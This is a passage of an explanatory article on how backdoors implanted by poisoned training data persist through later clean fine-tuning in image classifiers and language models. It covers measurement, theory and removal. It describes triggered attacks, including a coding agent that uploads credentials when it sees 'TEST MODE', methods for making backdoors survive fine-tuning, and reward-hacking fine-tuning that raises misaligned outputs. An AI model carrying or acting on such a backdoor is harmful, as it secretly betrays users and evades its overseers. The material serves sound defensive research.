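# Persistence of implanted backdoors through later training

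## What does it mean for a backdoor to persist, and how is it measured?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker implants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Companies usually train a model further after its first training, to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job, and most of this later training contains nothing the attacker wrote. A backdoor persists to the extent that it still works afterwards.

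### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

The simplest case is an image classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, using the original training images plus altered copies of some of them. In each copy they lit up a pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals, and changed the label to the next digit, so that a 1 was labelled 2, a 2 was labelled 3, and so on. The network gave the chosen wrong label to more than 99% of marked digits. On unmarked digits its error rate was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained only on the originals. In a similar test with a network that reads road signs, the mark was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign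 with 95% confidence.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. On the poisoned digits, a network gets the lowest loss by reading the digit correctly when the corner is dark and shifting the answer by one when the corner is lit. Training finds weights that do this within the original design, so the attacker doesn't have to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues could see some of these weights in the digit network, where a few first-layer filters had specialised in detecting the bright pixels. A user who tests the network on held-out images will miss the backdoor because those images don't contain the trigger.

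The same method works on language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built poisoned documents from the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents writes gibberish after the trigger and normal prose everywhere else. Another of their backdoors switches the model's output from English to German. If a model can act on a computer, the implanted behaviour can be an action. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE" makes a programming agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server. Their poisoned data paired a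 context containing the trigger, followed by the malicious command, with the same context without the trigger, followed by the normal next step. The clean examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, write the attacker's training objective as a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + L_backdoor(θ)

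Here θ is the model's weights, L_clean is the average of −log p(y | x) over ordinary prompts x and their proper responses y, and L_backdoor is the same average over triggered prompts and the responses the attacker wants. Clean fine-tuning, meaning further training on data with no poisoned examples, lowers L_clean or a similar loss. It includes no examples that bear directly on L_backdoor, so persistence depends on whether L_backdoor rises anyway.

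According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data, to plant a pattern, and the inputs at the time of use, to present it. However, the attacker may not need to control the inputs directly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing the company name "anthropic" as the trigger, and a victim's own requests may include such paths without any help from the attacker.

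### Where a backdoor enters, and what training follows

Developers build a language model in stages, and an attacker can implant a backdoor at any of them. The earlier the attacker implants it, the more clean training it has to survive.

| Stage | What the model learns from | A way in | Clean training that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token in a very large body of web text | Posting poisoned pages where a web crawl will collect them | All the stages below |
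| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example responses, which the model learns to reproduce | Slipping poisoned examples into the set, for instance through an outside contractor | Preference training, reinforcement learning |
| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse response | Marking the harmful response as the better one when the trigger is present | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning by users |
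| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Rewards for the model's own outputs | Corrupting the source of the rewards | Fine-tuning by users |

The usual method of preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO). It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT. *GREAT* (2025) describes an attack on this SFT-then-DPO sequence. In reinforcement learning, which uses algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, the reward may come from a checkable result, such as whether a program fixes a bug, or from a reward model, a second network that scores responses. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers attackers who poison the SFT data, the DPO data or the reward model used in PPO, alone and in combination.

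These stages differ greatly in size. Hu and colleagues pretrained their models on about 100 billion tokens. The clean training that followed used roughly 135,000 example responses plus 15,000 on safety, then 9,369 preference pairs, then 200 command-line tasks for RL. A backdoor learned from the web text therefore goes through several kinds of clean training, but on relatively little data.

An attacker who trains and publishes a model doesn't need access to anyone else's data, because they can poison their own training set or edit the weights directly. NIST warns that organisations become more exposed to such attacks as they rely on pre-trained models that they then fine-tune.

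### What researchers count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. Zhan and colleagues write it as

ASR(π) = E_x [ 1[ π(x + δ) = a\* ] ]

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of test inputs x for which the model π outputs the attacker's target a\* when the trigger δ is added. The false triggering rate is the same fraction measured without the trigger. Both are needed because a model that uploads credentials at every opportunity has an ASR of 100% but no backdoor, only a fault that any test would reveal. Zhan and colleagues produced such a model when they dropped one term from their training objective, and it gave the target output on 99% of clean inputs.

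Clean accuracy has two meanings in this literature. Cui and colleagues, like most researchers who study classifiers, use it for the model's score on ordinary tasks without the trigger. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of trigger-free outputs in which the model does not switch language, which equals one minus the false triggering rate. A model could score 100% on this second measure and still fail at ordinary tasks.

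Another measure is near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a string that resembles but doesn't match the trigger. A low value means that the model has learned a vaguer pattern than the attacker intended, so the backdoor is more likely to activate by accident and be discovered.

Some behaviour is hard to score as yes or no. For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues measure perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and count an attack as successful if per-token perplexity rises by more than 50 after the trigger.

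Persistence is how much of a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) is left after later training that the attacker does not control. Zhan and colleagues report the ASR after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues divide the final ASR by the initial one. This ratio allows comparison between backdoors that started at different levels, but it can make a weak backdoor look strong. In Cui and colleagues' results, an attack that edits the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fires on 53% of triggered inputs at release and 54% after clean fine-tuning, so its persistence is 100%, the same as for an attack that fires every time before and after.

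The ratio is also a poor measure of persistence when the poison is in the pretraining data. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format in which researchers test it, so the backdoor may barely show until SFT teaches that format. Hu and colleagues saw this in their largest model. Its ASR rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after SFT, which would give a persistence of about 300%.

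### How the count changes the verdict

Suppose that after safety training a model gives the implanted response to triggered prompts 8% of the time. A researcher who draws one response per prompt reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% and may well call the model nearly clean. A second researcher draws 32 responses per prompt and counts the attack as successful if at least one of them shows the implanted behaviour. If every prompt has the same 8% rate, the second researcher reports an ASR of 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93%, and calls the same model badly compromised.

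Hu and colleagues report both figures for their models, as Pass@1 and Pass@32. They lead with Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. The table compares their measurements after RL with the simple formula's predictions.

| Model and trigger | One response | 32 responses, predicted | 32 responses, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
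| Hypothetical model above | 8% | 93% | |
| 1.7 billion parameters, file path | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, file path | 50.9% | over 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, rare string | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

The measured values fall well short of the prediction because the formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to set off the backdoor. Real prompts differ, and some almost always fire while others almost never do. In the extreme case, a backdoor that fires every time on 8% of prompts and never on the rest scores 8% by both methods. An average rate of 8% per response is thus compatible with any 32-response figure from 8% to 93%, and nobody can convert one into the other afterwards. (Some of the gap in the table also comes from averaging three training runs with very different rates. It does not account for everything. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter runs the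 highest single-response rate was 25.7%, which should push the 32-response figure to practically 100%, and the highest figure in any run was 83.5%.)

Both methods are valid, since the single-response rate is the risk in one encounter with the trigger and the 32-response rate comes closer to the risk over a deployment. But drawing more responses also makes accidental matches more likely. A model that produces the target by chance once in 1,000 responses will score about 3% on the 32-response measure, so the trigger-free comparison must use the same number of responses.

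Zhan and colleagues use a strict measure. They take one response to each of 100 prompts with greedy decoding, which means that the model always outputs its most probable next token. This can hide a backdoor. If the malicious command has a 40% chance of starting at a given point and a harmless one has 60%, greedy decoding will never produce the malicious one there, while ordinary sampling would produce it 40% of the time. A hundred prompts is also a small sample. Eight successes out of 100 fit a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so a move from 7% to 8% between two stages of training is not evidence of a real change. Similarly, zero false alarms in 100 clean prompts still allows a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%.

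The trigger's position also affects ASR. After SFT, one 7-billion-parameter model in the same experiments had an ASR of 20% when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work and 2% when it appeared at the first possible point.

Measured persistence also depends on what counts as the implanted behaviour. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a blog post, re-examines a removal method on a model whose backdoor makes it reply with a fixed refusal sentence. The method cut the attack success rate by 95% when only exact matches of that sentence counted. However, many of the responses that no longer matched were refusals in slightly different words, and others were bad answers. The improvement was 46% when measured by how many good answers had returned, relative to how many the model gives without the trigger.

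### Who does the later training

The person who trains the model after the attacker may be a defender who suspects a backdoor and wants to remove it. Any procedure meant to remove a backdoor is called purification, and the defender can choose unusually harsh settings for it. Cui and colleagues also give the defender clean examples of the poisoned task to use in a "cleanup" stage. The defender has to keep the model useful, since wrecking it would also bring the ASR to zero. For this reason *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of earlier work on removal, counts a backdoor as removed only if the model still does reasonably well on three tests of general ability. Even then, the backdoor may only be suppressed, meaning that it no longer fires but a little more training brings it back.

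The other is a developer who does not suspect a backdoor and is training the model for another purpose. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built by giving another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, more pretraining, a short SFT stage and large-scale RL. (They do not suggest that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor.) Such a developer picks data and settings to suit the product, and may update all the weights or use LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition and leaves the original weights fixed. If this training removes a backdoor, it does so by accident. A determined defender may still be able to remove a backdoor that survives this kind of training, and a backdoor that a defender can remove with high learning rates may survive a routine product update, so evidence from one setting carries over poorly to the other.

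Researchers disagree about how often backdoors survive later training. A widely discussed 2024 experiment found that standard safety training left an implanted backdoor in place, but several other groups tried to build equally durable ones and failed. In the replication just mentioned, the outcome depended on the model, the method of implanting and even the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). Souly and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether backdoors introduced during pretraining survive safety training and called it "inconclusive".

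## Why does training on clean data often leave the trigger response in place?

A spam filter with two input features shows how much persistence follows simply from the absence of the trigger in clean data.

### A trigger weight that clean data cannot reach

The filter computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and lets an email through with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The ordinary feature x₁ is +1 if the email looks legitimate and −1 if it looks like spam. The trigger feature x₂ is 1 if the email contains an odd word that the attacker chose, and 0 otherwise. Suppose training on poisoned data left the weights at w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 10. Spam without the word scores −4 and gets through 1.8% of the time, while spam with the word scores −4 + 10 = 6 and gets through 99.75% of the time.

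A new owner now fine-tunes the filter on clean emails, none of which contains the word. For an email with correct answer y (1 for legitimate, 0 for spam), the gradient of the loss with respect to weight w_j is

(p − y) · x_j

Since x₂ is 0 in every clean email, the gradient for w₂ is zero at every step, and neither more clean data nor longer training on it will change w₂. The ordinary weight w₁ can still change, but it would have to grow from 4 to more than 10 before spam containing the word scored below zero.

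Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step regardless of the data. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.01, both ordinary choices for fine-tuning a language model, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.0000002. After 3,000 steps w₂ has shrunk by about 0.06%, from 10 to 9.994, and the filter still passes 99.75% of the spam that contains the word. Halving w₂ would take about 3.5 million steps. (This is how AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, applies decay. The older Adam, with decay added to the loss as a penalty, rescales each weight's gradient to a similar size, so a weight with no other gradient loses about 0.06 over the same 3,000 steps. That is trivial for a weight of 10 and fatal for a weight of 0.05.)

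*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows how to implant a backdoor of this kind in a linear model with a single poisoned sample, placed some distance along a chosen direction u, and bounds the harm to performance on clean data. The paper extends the attack to ReLU networks with any number of layers. Its proofs cover implanting the backdoor, not whether it survives later training, but if clean data hardly vary along u, clean training will hardly change the weights that respond to u.

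One theorem appears to contradict the spam filter. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount and so has a single lowest point. Clean training then brings the weights back to that point wherever the attacker left them. The number of steps needed to get within a distance ε of it is

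α γ_p / (ε (α σ_p + (1 − α) σ_b))

Here α is the poisoning rate, σ_p and σ_b are the smallest curvatures of the loss on poisoned and clean data, and γ_p is the largest curvature on poisoned data. If σ_p and σ_b are equal, the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor is proportional to α, so a backdoor from 10% poison takes ten times as many steps to remove as one from 1%.

The spam filter violates the theorem's assumption because its clean loss is flat along w₂. Adding a weight-decay penalty of 0.01 gives the loss a little curvature, so the theorem applies again, but only with a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t. With σ_b = 0.01, that rate is 100 at the first step and still 0.03 at step 3,000, which is over a thousand times the rate in the example above.

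Backdoors can still fade. Li and colleagues found that the image networks they tested lost theirs gradually over repeated updates. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their agents for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, at which a weight decay of 0.01 would shrink a weight by 0.15%. The attack success rate of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 20%, so something other than weight decay was weakening the backdoor.

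### Why real networks erode backdoors

Real networks don't have a separate weight for the trigger. If the spam filter has a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum of the two features, h = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, its score is s = u · h. With u = 2, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 5, the scores are the same as before. Training on clean emails still doesn't change v₂, but it does change u, which multiplies both features.

Suppose less confident answers fit the clean emails better, and fine-tuning lowers both u and v₁ from 2 to 1.8. Spam with the trigger word now scores u(v₂ − v₁) = 1.8 × 3.2 = 5.76, down from 6. If more confident answers fit better and both weights rise to 2.2, the score rises to 2.2 × 2.8 = 6.16. Clean training can therefore weaken or strengthen the backdoor even when no training email contains the trigger.

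A language model shares almost all its weights between triggered and ordinary inputs. The comment that triggers the credential upload in the agents of Zhan and colleagues goes through the same layers as the rest of the code, and the researchers had implanted the backdoor by updating every weight in the model. They also derived a general formula for the effect of one clean step. Write G_cl for the gradient of the clean loss and G_bd for the gradient of the backdoor loss, both taken at the weights θ that the attacker released. One step of clean training with learning rate η moves the weights to θ′ = θ − ηG_cl. If the backdoor loss is close to a straight line over so short a distance, then

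L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The clean step lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor, if the inner product is positive, and raises the loss if it is negative. Only weights that matter to both tasks contribute, so in the first spam filter w₂ contributes nothing.

### Strength and compatibility

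The formula has two parts that an attacker might influence, the initial loss and the inner product, and Zhan and colleagues define a measure for each:

S = −log(L_bd + ε)

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

S is backdoor strength, and the tiny constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. S is high when the model is very confident in the malicious response before later training starts. C is gradient compatibility, the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor gradient.

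Backdoored models that look the same at release can differ in strength. S = 2.3 corresponds to a loss of about 0.1, so the model gives the malicious command a probability of around 90%. At S = 10.9, the probability is about 99.998%. Both models would probably score close to 100% under greedy decoding, but the stronger backdoor can weaken more during later training and still work. In the spam filter, if clean training takes 5 points off the score of triggered spam, a backdoor that started at 6 ends at 1 and passes 73% of that spam, while one that started at 12 ends at 7 and passes 99.9%.

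The unmodified backdoors in the three models fit this account, as far as three models can show anything:

| Model size | Strength S | Compatibility C | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Compatibility is negative in all three models, so at release a training step on clean data works against the backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model has the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most of its backdoor.

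For a more controlled test, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model by adding two LoRA adapters in varying amounts, one to increase strength and the other to increase compatibility. They trained the strength adapter to lower the backdoor loss, with a penalty for damaging normal behaviour. They trained the compatibility adapter to lower the clean loss at weights shifted slightly in the direction that reinforces the backdoor, so that clean training tends to move the model in that direction. They then gave every variant the same clean fine-tuning at least twice, and compared groups in which one measure varied and the other stayed nearly constant.

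When compatibility was close to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning rose with strength, from 23% for the weakest variants to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants with strength between 12.8 and 13.0, and among those between 14.5 and 14.8, ASR generally rose with compatibility, with some dips. When the researchers replaced the compatibility adapter with random changes of the same kind, compatibility stayed at about 0.011 however large the changes were.

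The sweeps probably overstate how well these backdoors would work in practice. They used an early division of the data, in which the attacker's clean training set shared 470 complete examples with the developer's. The unmodified backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept a 40% attack success rate on that division, compared with 20% when the researchers kept the tasks separate. The researchers also measured compatibility on the data the developer would later use, which a real attacker would not have. The comparison between variants is still informative because all of them had the same advantage. Attackers can train for both properties using substitute data, and several attacks do.

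### What a local formula cannot predict

The formula describes a single small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and extending the formula in a straight line can be badly wrong. In the spam filter example, the backdoor loss at a triggered score of 12 is about 0.000006, and the curve is so flat there that a small change in the score barely affects the loss. Suppose each clean step lowers the score by 0.004. Extending the straight line over 3,000 steps predicts a final loss of about 0.00008, which is still almost perfect. But the score has actually fallen to 0, and the filter passes triggered spam only half the time. A strong backdoor can therefore seem untouched for most of the training and then fail quickly.

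Gradients also change direction as the weights move, so compatibility at release may be a poor guide to compatibility at step 2,000. In Zhan and colleagues' runs, ASR went up and down during fine-tuning instead of falling steadily. They accept that the formula does not predict the whole course of training or the effects of reinforcement learning. They also leave open how much strength and compatibility each contribute, since the two adapters change both together to some degree. The sweeps support using both measures to rank backdoors before fine-tuning, but not to forecast a particular ASR.

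### When there is little left to learn

The size of the clean gradient matters as well as its direction. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Amnesia* that a well-trained model has a small loss on its ordinary task, so fine-tuning it on more of the same task hardly changes its weights or disturbs the backdoor. In the spam filter, a legitimate email that the filter already passes with probability 98.2% contributes a gradient of 0.018, compared with 0.5 for an email on which the filter is undecided. Their defence first trains the model on random labels to raise the loss.

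*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracks clean loss and backdoor loss in image classifiers during ordinary fine-tuning after four different attacks. The experiments used all the available clean data to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. The models often stayed in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where both losses are low. Training that lowers only the clean loss does not push the weights out of this region, because the clean loss there is already low. Moving the weights away from their starting point helped to remove the backdoor without hurting ordinary performance.

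The argument applies a little differently to language models. Their loss never gets close to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, but the average gradient still shrinks as the model approaches the best it can do on a given dataset. An extra experiment by Zhan and colleagues is consistent with this. After they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 clean examples for about five passes, ASR was 20%. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered it only to 17%. They then continued training from that point in two ways. Using the same data again left ASR at 16% after 800 steps, while using 4,871 new examples lowered it to 2% after 3,100 steps.

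Fresh data may therefore erode a backdoor that repeated data leaves in place. However, the new examples also differed in that they recorded failed attempts at programming tasks rather than successful ones, and the researchers say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of novelty. They did not check whether the model remained equally useful.

### A direction of its own

Backdoors also survive when the model still has plenty to learn from clean data, so low loss on that data can't be the whole explanation. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained an image classifier for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using a small patch as the trigger. They then trained it for 100 epochs on clean images only. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73%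 to 91%, so the clean training changed the model a great deal, yet the attack success rate was 100% both before and after it.

Their explanation is that the two tasks use perpendicular directions in weight space, the space in which each weight is one coordinate. Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c the weights after the clean stage. The assumption is that the gradient of the network's output on a triggered input x_b is perpendicular to the whole change θ_c − θ_b. If the network is close to linear around θ_b, the output after clean training is

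f(x_b; θ_c) = f(x_b; θ_b) + ∇f(x_b; θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b) = f(x_b; θ_b)

because the inner product is zero. The response to the trigger doesn't change at all. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the theorem is only as good as the evidence that real networks satisfy it.

The evidence that the backdoor and clean gradients are perpendicular is approximate. The researchers found that the two tended towards a right angle for most of the attacks they studied, but they count about 70° as perpendicular for a deep network. In the experiment with separate stages, the angle was 71° at the end of the first stage and 73° at the end of the second. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, whereas two random directions in a space of millions of dimensions have a cosine very close to zero. The two tasks are therefore mostly separate but still overlap, which is consistent with the backdoor surviving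 in this experiment and eroding in others.

Other researchers have tried to find the backdoor's direction and remove it. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, worked with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Their method is a form of arithmetic on weights:

1. Take the backdoored model θ_b and fine-tune it briefly on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's labels. This pushes the weights further in the direction that serves the backdoor.
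2. Subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference τ is an estimate of the backdoor's direction, the "trigger vector".
3. Go back to θ_b and move the opposite way, to θ_b − ατ, choosing the scale α on a small validation set.

In the first tests, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder as a classifier on three datasets, with 3% of the images poisoned. They used three kinds of trigger: a patch, a faint overlay of noise and a slight warping. Subtracting the trigger vector removed at least 97.9% of the attack success rate (ASR) in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger. For the patch on ImageNet, ASR fell from 93.6% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. Across these tests and larger ones, the models kept 96% of their clean accuracy on average.

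For the larger tests, the researchers implanted the backdoors with 500,000 image-caption pairs. They compared their method, which used 1,500 triggered pairs, with ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR).

| CLIP version and trigger | Backdoored | After clean fine-tuning | After subtracting the trigger vector |
|---|---|---|---|
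| Smaller, patch | 61.7% / 84.5% | 51.4% / 13.7% | 59.3% / 0.4% |
| Smaller, noise | 61.4% / 99.7% | 51.8% / 2.0% | 60.5% / 0.1% |
| Larger, patch | 74.9% / 99.9% | 69.7% / 58.0% | 74.2% / 0.1% |
| Larger, noise | 74.8% / 99.9% | 69.3% / 14.3% | 74.3% / 0.2% |
| Larger, optimised patch | 74.8% / 100.0% | 71.2% / 93.3% | 72.7% / 0.1% |

Clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points and still left much of the backdoor in the larger model. It changed the weights substantially, but mostly in directions that did not affect the trigger response. Subtraction changed the weights along one direction and lowered accuracy by about 2 points at most.

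The trigger vector also worked on other models. A vector computed from an ImageNet classifier with the patch trigger cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoored CIFAR-100 classifier from 99.9% to 0.02%. It also cut the ASR of a scene classifier with the same patch but a different target label from 91.2% to 1.0%. The vector therefore captures something about how the trigger overrides the normal answer, which is more than a link between one patch and one label. The vector for the noise trigger transferred less well, leaving the scene classifier with an ASR of 5% and reducing its accuracy by 12 points.

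These results depend on having triggered examples. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to reconstruct one, and subtraction with reconstructed triggers left a 15% ASR for the patch on the larger model. The reconstruction tool could not detect the optimised patch. Successful subtraction also doesn't prove that the two tasks are neatly separate, because training to raise the backdoor loss on the same triggered examples also brought ASR to 0.02% or less on the larger model. To test separation more directly, Abdelraheem and colleagues split the total weight change into the trigger vector and a remainder. Over a wide range of scales, each part mostly affected only its own kind of input.

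The same pattern appears in models that answer questions about images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning left ASR above 83% for five of six attacks on LLaVA, an open model, in an image-captioning task. On a second model, clean fine-tuning cut one attack's ASR to 0.2%, but the score on ordinary questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7. Removing specific directions from the weights worked against all the attacks and often improved ordinary performance. For one attack on LLaVA, the removal raised the captioning score from 108 to 130, which suggests that the backdoor had taken over directions the model needed for normal work.

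A separate direction thus helps an attacker when an unsuspecting developer trains on clean data, but it also helps a defender who can find the direction. Zhang and colleagues found that existing defences did worse against attacks with low orthogonality, in which the backdoor is less separate. When they made the effect of a patch attack's trigger depend on the image's original class, the attack became less orthogonal and harder to remove with one of the standard defences.

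### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also help create a backdoor if the model trains on it together with the poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on examples of reward hacking (gaming a task's stated criteria). Each example carried an instruction saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The researchers then asked unrelated questions under the same instruction and measured how often the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% before fine-tuning and 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone. It rose to 15.7% when those examples made up only 20% of the training set and the rest were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

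A second experiment found a much larger effect. The poisoned data was 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer only in German, in response to prompts that all included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them never answered in German. Adding 100,000 lists written without that instruction, for users with other names or no name, produced a model that answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

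Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model much like the spam filter. In the poisoned examples two features always appear together, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the data can't show which of them goes with the behaviour. Training prefers small weight changes, and a small change to the weight of a large feature is enough to fit the data. The task is the larger feature, so it gets the credit, and the name gets almost none. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The model predicts that the share of the behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation after the trigger is

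L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, and a and c are the resistance to changing the task weight and the trigger weight, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The constants were not measured, but the formula has the right shape and correctly predicts that dissimilar clean data has less effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, when school math problems replaced the matched clean answers, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with the poison alone.

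These experiments mix clean and poisoned data in one training set, so they do not show that later clean training strengthens an existing backdoor. The order matters, as the spam filter's gradients show. Suppose a model has learned from poisoned examples alone and has put the behaviour almost entirely on the task weight. Later clean examples push that weight down and give the trigger weight no gradient, so the behaviour disappears. In a mixed training set, the clean examples also push the task weight down, but the model can then fit the remaining poisoned examples only by raising the trigger weight.

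## Does clean fine-tuning remove backdoors from image classifiers?

Clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors, and the ones that survive are often those that needed the least poisoned data to implant. Most research on purification has used small image classifiers and similar experiments. Researchers poison part of a standard training set, often CIFAR-10 (50,000 images), and train a network on it. They then fine-tune the network on a small set of clean images, as a defender who doesn't know the trigger would, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy.

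### The poisoning rate

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, implanted backdoors in ResNet-18, a common image network, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They used four attacks:

- BadNets, a small patch.
- Blended, a faint picture laid over the whole image.
- SSBA, an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.
- A label-consistent attack, which puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that every label is correct.

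The defender had 2% of the original training images, all clean, and could use them either for fine-tuning all the weights or for linear probing, which retrains only the last layer.

At poisoning rates of 10% and above, both linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning worked against the first three attacks. Linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, both methods failed, except that they still worked against the label-consistent attack at 5%. At 1%, the patch backdoor fired on 100% of triggered images before either method was applied, 100% after linear probing and 99.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in two other networks and on a set of traffic signs.

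This is the opposite of the convex-loss theorem of Li and colleagues, in which a backdoor is slower to remove when more of the training data is poisoned. It also favours the attacker, who needs to alter 250 images for a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5,000 for a rate of 10%.

Fine-tuning can fail to remove backdoors even at a 10% poisoning rate. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a close relative of ResNet-18 on clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The patch backdoor's success rate fell from 94% to 2%, but Blended's fell only from 98% to 82% and SSBA's from 97% to 90%. Zhu and colleagues had more clean data than Min and colleagues, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference between their results. They also trained the backdoored network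 at a learning rate of 0.01, whereas Min and colleagues started at 0.1, but neither study isolates the cause.

### Tangled features

Min and colleagues trace the effect to the network's features, the list of numbers that the layers before the last one compute from an image. The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. The researchers plotted the features in two dimensions for the Blended attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a separate cluster from the clean images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups overlapped.

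A small example shows why a backdoor is harder to remove when the features of triggered images overlap with those of the target class. Suppose the score for the target class is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − 5, both weights start at 1, and the network picks the class when the score is positive. Clean images of the target class have features (10, 0), and clean images of other classes have (0, 0). Triggered images have features (0, 10) if the training data contained a lot of poison and (9, 1) if it contained little. Both score 5, so both backdoors work. If w₁ stays at 1, retraining the last layer removes the first backdoor when w₂ drops below 0.5, but removes the second only when w₂ drops below −4, because w₁f₁ already adds 9 to the score.

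The example also leaves a gap in the explanation. The clean images have f₂ = 0, so clean training would never change w₂, just as it never changed the trigger weight in the spam filter. Separate features make it possible to remove the backdoor, but only if something changes the weight. In a real network, clean images probably activate every feature a little, and the learning rates for linear probing were high, between 0.3 and 0.7. Even so, the patch backdoor of Zhang and colleagues shows that a backdoor with separate features doesn't always go away.

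### Forcing the features to move

If the features are the problem, a defender has to change them as well as the last layer. Min and colleagues first tried two crude methods that replace the last layer's weights with random ones. One then fine-tunes the whole network. The other freezes the random layer and trains everything before it, so the features have to adapt to a layer that never learned the backdoor.

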